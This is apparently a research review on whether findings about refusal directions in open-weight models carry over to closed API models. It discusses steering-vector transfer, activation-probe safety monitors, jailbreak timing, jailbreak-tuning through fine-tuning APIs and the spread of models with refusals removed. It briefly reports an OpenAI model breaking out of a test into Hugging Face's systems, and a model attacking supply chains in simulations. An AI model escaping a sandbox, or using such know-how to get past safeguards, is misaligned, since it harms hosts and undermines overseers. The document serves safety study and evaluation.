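The answer depends largely on what a researcher expects to carry over. The weakest claim about refusal directions is that the *method* works elsewhere, so repeating Arditi and colleagues' procedure on a new model will teach the researcher something. A stronger claim is that the new model has the same *kind of structure*, with one direction that switches refusal on and off. The strongest claim is that a *particular vector or component* carries over, so a direction found in one model also works in another.

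A method can be useful even on models with a different internal structure. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the usual method to reasoning models and found that removing one direction stops refusal less reliably in those models.

A vector from one model can't be used unchanged in most others. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B and the largest Gemma 3 model differ in length, so a vector from one can't be added to the other. Even if the lengths matched, the 200th number would probably represent something different in each model, because each training run arranges information in the activations differently. Researchers first have to fit a mapping between the models, which requires activations or weights from both.

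### When do two models have the same mechanism?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells from different brains by their function, connections and development. The table applies them to refusal directions.

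| Criterion | What it would mean for a refusal direction | Evidence from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Removing it reduces refusal and adding it causes refusal | Held in Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, less reliably in reasoning models |
| Positional | It works at a similar depth and token position | Arditi and colleagues had to search for the best layer and position in each model |
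| Developmental | It appears at a similar stage of training | Researchers could test this on the saved versions of Olmo 3 |
| Relational | Similar components write to it and read from it | Arditi and colleagues examined the attention heads that feed it in one small Qwen model |
| Configurational | It has a similar place in the geometry of the activations | Zhao and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in three models |

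Trott treats the functional criterion as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. Refusal directions meet this criterion in many open models, but there is little evidence on whether they meet the other four.

Trott's own experiment was on attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one, which is much simpler behavior than refusal. Trott used small base models from the public Pythia collection, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

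The heads emerged at about the same point in training in every Pythia model, after about 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens), and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position varied far more, especially between model sizes. If refusal behaves similarly, the claim that some layer controls refusal is more likely to hold across models than the claim that layer 14 does. But this is only suggestive evidence, because Pythia models are tiny and have had no refusal training.

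Some mechanisms are more likely to be universal. Trott's main example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Ms" comes up. Researchers have found these heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training. Trott links their prevalence to their usefulness, because copying repeated sequences helps a model predict the next token, which pretraining rewards in every language model.

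There is less reason to expect a universal mechanism for refusal than for induction, because refusal comes mostly from post-training. Each company designs its own post-training, and companies want their models to refuse different things. Finding induction heads across models is therefore poor evidence that a closed model refuses the way Llama does.

Trott also points out that researchers have no clear idea what a representative sample of language models would be. Cognitive scientists had a similar problem when they drew conclusions about human minds mostly from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models, but these belong to only five families, and all their developers had chosen to publish the weights.

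### The models that interpretability papers study

The sample is also skewed towards weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built the NDIF service, took 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research. For each paper, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model it studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Few studied models that scored 70% or more.

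Counting only the largest model in each paper overstates the size of the models researchers typically studied, since many papers also used smaller ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated missing MMLU scores from those of the nearest comparable models. They found that researchers still preferred weak models after strong ones were no longer scarce, and they suspect that the engineering needed to run large models was part of the reason.

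The survey describes the field up to 2024. Small models have improved a lot since then, so a paper on Llama 3.1 8B would no longer fall into the bottom group. Dong and colleagues' 2026 audit suggests that researchers still work mostly with small models, but it covers computational linguistics as a whole, and interpretability papers may differ.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon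 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider.

The gap between open and closed models looks larger in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that comparison, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet. The UK's AI Security Institute compared somewhat older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

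The measured gap between open and closed models can vary considerably by benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the fairer comparison.

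None of these figures is for the kind of model that refusal studies typically use. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, nearly 140 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who says that open models are three months behind and then runs the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is assuming that the results carry over from a small model to a large one and from an open model to a closed one. Repeating the experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro would remove most of the difference in size but cost much more.

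#### Equal scores, different refusals

Even a perfect match in capability would not settle whether findings carry over from open models to closed ones, because these indices measure what a model can do, not what it refuses to do. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks.

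Its successor, GLM-5.3, shows a similar pattern. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. A "safeguarded" model may include filters as well as its own refusal training, so the comparison is better evidence about the products than about the models' internals.

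The most capable open model may be a bad stand-in for a closed one in interpretability research. Someone who wants to know how Claude refuses cyberattack requests will learn little from a model that hardly ever refuses them. A weaker open model that refuses more firmly could be a better subject, although differences in size and ability would add their own uncertainty to the comparison.

### The proposal for small "analog" models

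*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would give researchers better stand-ins for frontier models. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would have to follow it within one to three months with a small open analog, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, then distil the larger model into it. It would release the weights, a general description of the training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation, under a permissive licence.

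Outside researchers could then look for safety problems and remedies in the analog, and the company could apply their findings to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues present this as a compromise. Earlier proposals to regulate frontier models failed largely because critics thought they would slow innovation, whereas researchers could study an analog without exposing the company's main product.

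#### Moving a steering vector to a larger model

The proposal depends on the claim that interventions found in small open models reliably transfer to much larger closed ones. Its main evidence is two 2025 studies of steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Oozeer and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, so that a trigger phrase set off bad behaviour, and found a vector that suppressed it. They then trained a small network to translate activations from this model into those of a larger one. By Upadhyay and colleagues' account, the translated vector reduced the backdoor's success from about 100% to under 5%, both in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and in a Llama model with 3 billion. Vectors made directly in the larger models did at most two percentage points better. Across seven behaviours,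 refusal among them, translated vectors typically came within 5% to 10% of the originals. (Oozeer is also one of the four authors of the proposal.)

Lee and colleagues used a simpler translation. If *e(i)* is the small model's embedding of token *i* and *E(i)* is the large model's, they looked for the matrix *W* that minimises:

*Σ ‖W e(i) − E(i)‖²*

They fitted *W* on 100,000 random tokens. Multiplying a steering vector by *W* converts it to the right length for the larger model. After this conversion, seven vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters had the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter model as its own vectors, at every strength tested. Each of the two studies cost less than $80 in GPU time.

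These results are striking, and the transfer from Qwen to Llama shows that a vector from one model family can sometimes work in another. But they fall well short of establishing the claim. The largest increase in size was eightfold, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. Lee and colleagues found that the embeddings of models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters are arranged very similarly, but they did not steer the 70-billion-parameter model. Both studies also used only open-weight models, so neither tested a commercial model's safety training.

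Upadhyay and colleagues cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. If it is right, large models from different companies should resemble one another more than small ones do, which would make findings about large open models more likely to hold for closed ones. This argument is more convincing for concepts such as "poison", which any model needs to understand text, than for the step from recognising a poison to refusing to discuss it.

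The evidence supports the proposal better than it supports using today's open models as stand-ins for closed ones. A company would distil the analog from the model that researchers want to understand, and Angell and colleagues found that training one model to imitate another made their internal representations more similar. Nobody has done this with Llama and Claude. Imitation also makes jailbreaks transfer better, so a good analog would help attackers develop jailbreaks for the original model. To address this risk, the proposal requires a security evaluation before release and allows a delay of up to three months.

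A translation also needs access to both models. Outsiders could find a vector in the analog, but only the company could fit *W* and check whether the vector works in the large original model. The proposed compliance reports cover how and when a company made its analog, but not whether outsiders' findings held up in the original. Unless companies must report this too, researchers might study analogs for years without learning how well they substitute for the originals.

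#### What an analog would cost

Upadhyay and colleagues price an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, about 0.1% of what they take a frontier model to cost. Most of that is $70,053 for 5,700 GPU-hours of training from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for a data-centre GPU, those hours would cover:

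*(5,700 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴) / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ tokens*

The estimate corresponds to 170 billion training tokens, but developers train base models on trillions, so an analog trained on "identical" data would cost much more. Training on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million, or roughly 4% of the frontier budget that the estimate implies. A company that can afford the large model can afford that, so the mistake weakens the claim that an analog is inexpensive more than it weakens the proposal itself.

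### Probes inside Gemini and Claude

The most direct evidence about closed models comes from the companies that own them. In January 2026, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic described using activation probes to detect misuse of their commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic tool, the linear probe, back to a 2016 paper and compares several published designs with its own.

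They wanted to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second language model read every prompt works well but can double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies the activation *x(j)* at each of *n* tokens by a learned vector *w* and takes the average:

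*score = (1/n) Σ w · x(j)*

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly on long inputs. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a prompt each score 4 and all the others score 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in one of 2,000 tokens it is 0.02, and the probe misses the attack. The design that Kramár and colleagues preferred computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which is 4 for both prompts.

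With this change, the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs in versions of Gemini available to the public. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

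The probe failed to generalise even within a single model, because researchers had trained it on short prompts and users send long ones. Most refusal experiments on open models such as Llama and Qwen use requests of a sentence or two, so their results may not hold for long documents, even in the same model.

Anthropic's system is designed to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe on the model's activations that screens every conversation while the model writes its answer. If the probe flags a conversation, a second stage combines a probe's score with that of a separate classifier model. Like Google's researchers, Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging over a short window of tokens helps, because it prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm.

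In a silent run on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations (about one in 2,000), whereas an earlier version had refused 0.38%. The new system also needed over 40 times less computation than a single large classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This result is for the whole system, of which the probe is only one part.

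In both papers, company staff describe their own product, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Still, a company has little reason to deploy a monitor that doesn't work, so deployment is good evidence that the *method* carries over to large closed models. There is also some evidence of a shared *structure*. Anthropic's linear probe could pick out harmful conversations, so the model's activations contain a roughly linear signal of harm, much as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen. The papers provide no evidence that a *particular vector* carries over, because the companies trained their probes on their own models' activations rather than importing a direction from an open one.

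A probe only reads activations, so its success can't show whether a single direction controls refusal in Gemini or Claude. Arditi and colleagues' experiment could show this, and it needs only a few hundred prompts and access to the model's internals. A company could repeat it on its flagship model and publish the refusal rates with and without the direction. The Goodfire researchers who are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models may also be able to run it, if their agreement allows them to change activations as well as read them.

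## What can be learned from an API-only model, and what does its interface hide?

A researcher who studies Claude or ChatGPT from outside sees little more than the model's replies. One harmful reply proves that the system can produce it, but replies are much weaker evidence of how often the model refuses, whether it refuses more than a competing model, or why it refuses.

Michaelov and colleagues trace this weakness to three problems with what they call closed models, systems that take in text and return text through a hidden process.

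The *versioning problem* is that providers update models under the same name, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of the test, because both versions are no longer available. The problem also affects companies' own comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

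The *credit assignment problem* is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a product caused its behaviour. The product may combine the language model with a hidden system prompt, filters, web search, a memory of past chats and an undisclosed sampling method. Sometimes outsiders cannot even tell which model answered. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Fable 5 routes requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so when Fable 5 appears to refuse a dangerous biology question, the refusal may have come from Opus 4.8.

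The *information restriction problem* is that a model's text output leaves out most of what it computed. Suppose Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model with a grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but if neither word is its first choice, neither appears in the reply. Asking the model which word is more likely doesn't solve this, because a model cannot directly read its own probabilities. Replies also cannot show which of two refused requests came closer to succeeding.

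Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by which of these problems affect them. The examples from refusal research are added here.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | One prompt gets a harmful answer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that someone can check | The model drafts test requests and a person reviews them | Yes | Yes |
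| Evaluation | Measuring how many of 200 requests a model refuses | Only in principle, if researchers can get round the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparison | Finding out which of two models refuses more | Only in principle, with credit assignment to deal with as well | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Testing whether the word "kill" causes refusals | Only in principle, with all three problems to deal with | Yes |
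| Explaining behaviour from internals | Finding the layers that control refusal | No | Sometimes, since it may also take training data or code |

A provider could largely solve the versioning problem by letting users pick an exact version and guaranteeing access to it for a reasonable period. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does this. They also see no reliable way for outsiders to solve credit assignment currently. They advise using an open-weight model wherever possible, and they want reviewers to be free to reject papers that leave out this information.

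That standard is strict, and it fits a chatbot in a browser best. Through a programming interface, a researcher can often request a dated version and write the system prompt, which removes some of the uncertainty. A measurement that nobody can repeat may still be useful, because people who used a product in May benefit from knowing how it behaved then. Exceptions to the standard are harder to justify when a paper draws a general conclusion, such as that one company's safety training works better than another's.

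### Why did the refusal rate fall?

Suppose a researcher sends the same 200 harmful requests to a commercial chatbot in March and again in May, and collects one reply to each. The chatbot refuses 180 in March and 160 in May. (These figures are invented.)

If 26 requests went from refusal to compliance and six went the other way, the first step is to rule out chance. If nothing had changed, a request that flipped would be equally likely to flip in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. So something probably changed, but a researcher can't tell what it was from the replies.

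| Possible cause | How it could lower the rate | What the researcher can try from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider replaced or retrained it | Request the March version by its date, if the provider still offers it |
| The system prompt | The provider rewrote its hidden instructions | Repeat the test through the programming interface with a fixed system prompt |
| A filter | The provider made it more lenient | Check whether a stock refusal message has become rarer |
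| The sampling | The provider raised the default temperature | Fix the temperature, if the interface allows it, and collect many replies |
| The account | The March account had a stricter setting | Compare results with a colleague's account |

A higher temperature can lower the count even if the model hasn't changed, because it lets less likely replies through.

It is easy to overlook that refusals can depend on the account making the requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, and the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk. Sending two hundred harmful requests might well put a researcher's account in that group. If the researcher then opened a new account for the May test, the refusal rate could fall even though the provider had changed nothing.

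None of these checks is conclusive, because several things can change at once. With a downloaded model, the researcher could rerun the March weights under the March settings. If the refusals came back, they must have stopped because of something the researcher had changed.

### The filters around a model

Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in 2026, interact with a system of safety checks as well as the model itself. Fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In two of the three GPT-5.6 models, some of these classifiers read the model's activations, much like the probes in Gemini and Claude, and the system can pause a reply while it checks for harm. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, then examines flagged conversations and blocks high-risk replies.

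OpenAI can measure these layers separately. Without filters, GPT-5.5 replied safely to 95.8% of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol to 94.3% and GPT-6 Astra to 99.8%. In a separate test, the GPT-5.6 filters flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology material and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity material.

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, then, unsafe replies from the model itself rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. Suppose that in both cases the filters catch 94.8% of the unsafe replies. Users would get unsafe replies at these rates:

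*GPT-5.5: 0.042 × 0.052 ≈ 0.22%*

*GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.30%*

An outsider would have to send each model roughly 32,000 such requests to distinguish a gap this small from chance. The real rates will differ, because OpenAI built its tests from difficult cases and a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the filters. But the calculation shows how a good filter can hide a decline in the model behind it.

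A filter can also make a model look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests without being redesigned for each one. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Someone who saw only the final 0% result could not tell whether the model had refused or a filter had blocked the attack.

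Selected testers, unlike ordinary customers, can study a model with individual safeguards switched off. OpenAI has let the UK's AISI do this and also use versions of its models with some guardrails removed. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off the cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

### What only a live system can show

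These filters are also the best reason to test API-only models, since experiments on downloaded weights can't show how well the filters work. The most capable models and the most widely used chatbots are API-only, and researchers can study them without their own GPUs.

Researchers can show that a jailbreak exists without knowing which component failed, but people may still disagree about whether the answer was harmful. SecurityWeek reports that soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disputed one hacker's claim to have jailbroken it.

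Outsiders can also test at a large scale. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, making hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful aims. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed, and the same five judged all three targets. This is a fair way to compare the products, but it is less clear how well it compares the underlying models, because on sensitive topics a test of Fable 5 may partly be a second test of Opus 4.8.

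*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports a simpler comparison by the security group 0DIN. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The trend is encouraging, but better refusal training or better classifiers could explain it. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

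### How long do experts need to break a system?

A success rate is a poor measure of how much work an attack took, so AISI also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, describes two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break and the second took over seven hours.

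Both tests, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, concerned biological misuse, which is one of the areas companies defend most heavily. The first attack was already public, whereas the experts had to invent the second. The measure therefore captures the effort of finding a jailbreak but not of reusing one, which may take only minutes once somebody has published it.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and two unnamed models are a small sample. Other results from the team show how much the answer depends on what it tests:

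- **Topic.** One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.
- **Provider.** Among recent models, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.
- **Access.** Davies reports much less progress where attackers hold the weights. Open-weight models fell far faster than well-defended closed ones, in about the same time as poorly defended closed ones.

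AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Improvements in robustness seem to come from companies' investment in defences, since more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The gap between open and closed models in these tests exists partly because the closed models were tested as products with added defenses, while the open models were tested without them. Attackers who have the weights face no filters, and the developer cannot patch a copy that it doesn't host. The attack times therefore don't show that closed models have better refusal training.

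Reports from 2026 suggest that the best defences can still be broken within hours. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of cybersecurity testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours.

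These results concern cybersecurity, not biology, so they do not continue the earlier series. The GPT-5.6 testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived, which real attackers cannot do. But attackers may soon need less expert time, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

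### Token probabilities and fine-tuning

A few interfaces return the probabilities of the tokens in a reply along with the text, which lets a researcher see how close the model came to starting its reply differently. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that has given users the probability of any token they choose or the full list of token probabilities.

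One reason to hold the list back is that it reveals part of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. The reason lies in the last step of the computation, where the model multiplies its final vector *h* by a large table *W* to get a score for every token:

*z = W h*

In a model with three tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden vector of one number, a table of (2, 1, −1) turns a vector of 2 into the scores (4, 2, −2) and a vector of 3 into (6, 3, −3). Every list of scores is a multiple of the same three numbers, so an outsider who collects a few lists can tell that the hidden vector has length one. Llama 3.1 8B works the same way with 128,256 scores and a vector of 4,096 numbers. The lists can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, however many prompts someone sends. An outsider can count those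 ways to find the length of the vector, and can also recover much of the table from the lists.

This exposes only one of the model's many layers, which is far from enough to copy the model. But it gives a company that keeps its architecture secret a reason to return only a few probabilities, and jailbreak researchers then lose a useful measurement.

Fine-tuning interfaces carry a more serious risk. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) showed that customers could use them to remove the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even where the host screened the training data. AISI also warns that fine-tuning access may add weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. If providers respond with stricter screening, researchers will have to account for another hidden component. When a fine-tuned model still refuses, the training may have failed to change it, or the screening may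 have kept out the examples that mattered.

### Bans, vetted access and withdrawn models

A company's defences include restrictions on customers' accounts. OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow down anyone who keeps probing for dangerous biology. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests looks much like the person those measures are meant to stop, so a ban could end the study halfway. A stricter setting on the account might do more damage, because the researcher would keep collecting data without knowing that the conditions had changed.

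OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber for vetted security researchers and defenders, and Trusted Access to Biology Research for vetted life-sciences organisations. Both programmes allow some requests that the filters would otherwise block, but OpenAI still monitors use and prohibits the most dangerous kinds of help. Someone who studies why models refuse requests about fraud or drugs doesn't obviously qualify for either.

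Vetted access differs from a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who test a system in good faith and within agreed rules. A company can approve a researcher's access and still keep the right to revoke it. For jailbreak research, a useful safe harbour would also have to protect accounts, since a ban can stop a study without a lawsuit.

Even a researcher in good standing can lose access to a model. Providers routinely retire old versions, and 0DIN's unfinished test shows that access can also end abruptly. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication requires evaluators to keep access to a model after newer ones replace it. Without that access, others can check the analysis from saved replies, but they can't repeat the experiment.

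### Which kind of model suits which question?

| Research question | API-only model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone get a harmful answer from this commercial service today? | Yes, and one success proves it | No, a prompt developed on an open model still needs testing on the service |
| How well do the model and its filters work together? | Yes, for the system as it stood on the test date | Only for a system the researchers assemble themselves |
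| How often does the model itself refuse? | Rarely, because filters and hidden prompts affect the count | Yes |
| Why did the refusal rate change? | Seldom, unless the provider discloses what it altered | Yes, by rerunning stored versions with one change at a time |
| How close did a refused request come to succeeding? | Sometimes, if the interface returns token probabilities | Yes |
| Which internal computations cause a refusal? | No, unless the company grants access to the internals | Yes, through experiments that change activations or weights |
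| Which training examples taught the model to refuse? | No | Only if the model is fully open |
| What could someone get by retraining the model? | Only where the provider offers fine-tuning, and within its limits | Yes |
| How do the most capable models behave? | Yes, for those on public release | Only by extrapolation |
| Can another laboratory repeat the experiment in five years? | Probably not | Yes, with a stored copy of the weights and settings |

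## Does this research help attackers, and should weights be released for it?

When someone reports a new jailbreak of Claude, Anthropic can update its filters and protect every user at once. Meta cannot do that for Llama 3.1 8B, because people run their own copies. AISI points out that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Attackers can therefore use a published weakness for as long as anyone keeps the weights.

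Publishing another jailbreak for an open-weight model usually gives attackers little extra help, since they could already retrain the model to stop refusing. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreak prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Publication helps attackers more when the attack also works on commercial models, or when it offers an easier way to remove refusals from later open models.

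### Models shared with their refusals removed

People have used the research on refusal directions to produce and share many altered models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 original models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The methods it describes include fine-tuning, merging an altered model with another one, and removing refusal directions, for which it cites Arditi and colleagues.

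Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally, and people published about 89 original altered models a month. Then somebody released software that automated the removal of refusal directions. Over the next four and a half months, people published about 338 a month on average, and the number of people or groups who had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. If the old rate had continued, about 1,100 fewer altered models would have existed by March 2026.

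The research made it cheaper and easier to remove refusals, but people could already do it, so the research isn't to blame for all of these models. The jump came more than a year after Arditi and colleagues published, once somebody had turned the method into convenient software. People were also sharing such models well before the paper. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count, identified 11,598 on Hugging Face, and the number of newly created ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The two studies searched for and classified models differently, so their totals don't show a trend.

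The number of altered models is also a poor measure of harm, because an attacker needs only one that works. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began in mid-2025, before the automated software existed, so most of it can't be due to that software. 10a Labs links the growth to the models becoming easier to install.

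Taking down an altered model does little once others have copied it. One account responsible for 11% of the compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face since the study, but each original has an average of 2.4 copies, often under other people's accounts and on other sites.

### What defenders have gained

The usual reply is that defenders need to know about these weaknesses too. Thinking Machines, an American company that released its open-weight Inkling model in July 2026, makes a strong version of this argument. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says we understand how shallow refusal is "only because researchers could study open weights directly". Its examples are GCG, the refusal direction, and a finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

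These discoveries could have been made without releasing weights. Outsiders weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, without access to its weights, and a company's own staff could have made the other discoveries on a private model. But the staff might not have published them, and other laboratories could not have repeated the experiments.

Defences in commercial use that clearly rest on this work are harder to find. Snare and HARC, which respond to suffix attacks and to the separation of harm from refusal, are research methods. The probes in Gemini and Claude use an idea similar to the refusal direction, but linear probes predate research on refusal in chat models. Thinking Machines also points to gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of safety classifiers that OpenAI made by fine-tuning gpt-oss. These are useful, but OpenAI could have built them without releasing the gpt-oss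 weights.

Defenders use open models directly. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Peter Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. This is a good argument for having open models available, but not for publishing jailbreaks.

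The research has more clearly influenced release decisions. If developers know that people will remove a model's refusals once its weights are released, they have to consider what the model could do without them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied how attackers might misuse gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. This "malicious fine-tuning" removed refusals and also trained the model to get better at the dangerous tasks. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other open and closed models.

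OpenAI wanted to know two things:

- **Could an attacker bring gpt-oss-120b up to "High" capability in either domain?** "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's own risk framework. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach it, even with OpenAI's own training methods.
- **Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?** OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version.

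The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" threshold. Wallace said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that the fine-tuned model was marginally better at biology than other open-weight models but did not "substantially push the frontier". OpenAI released the weights.

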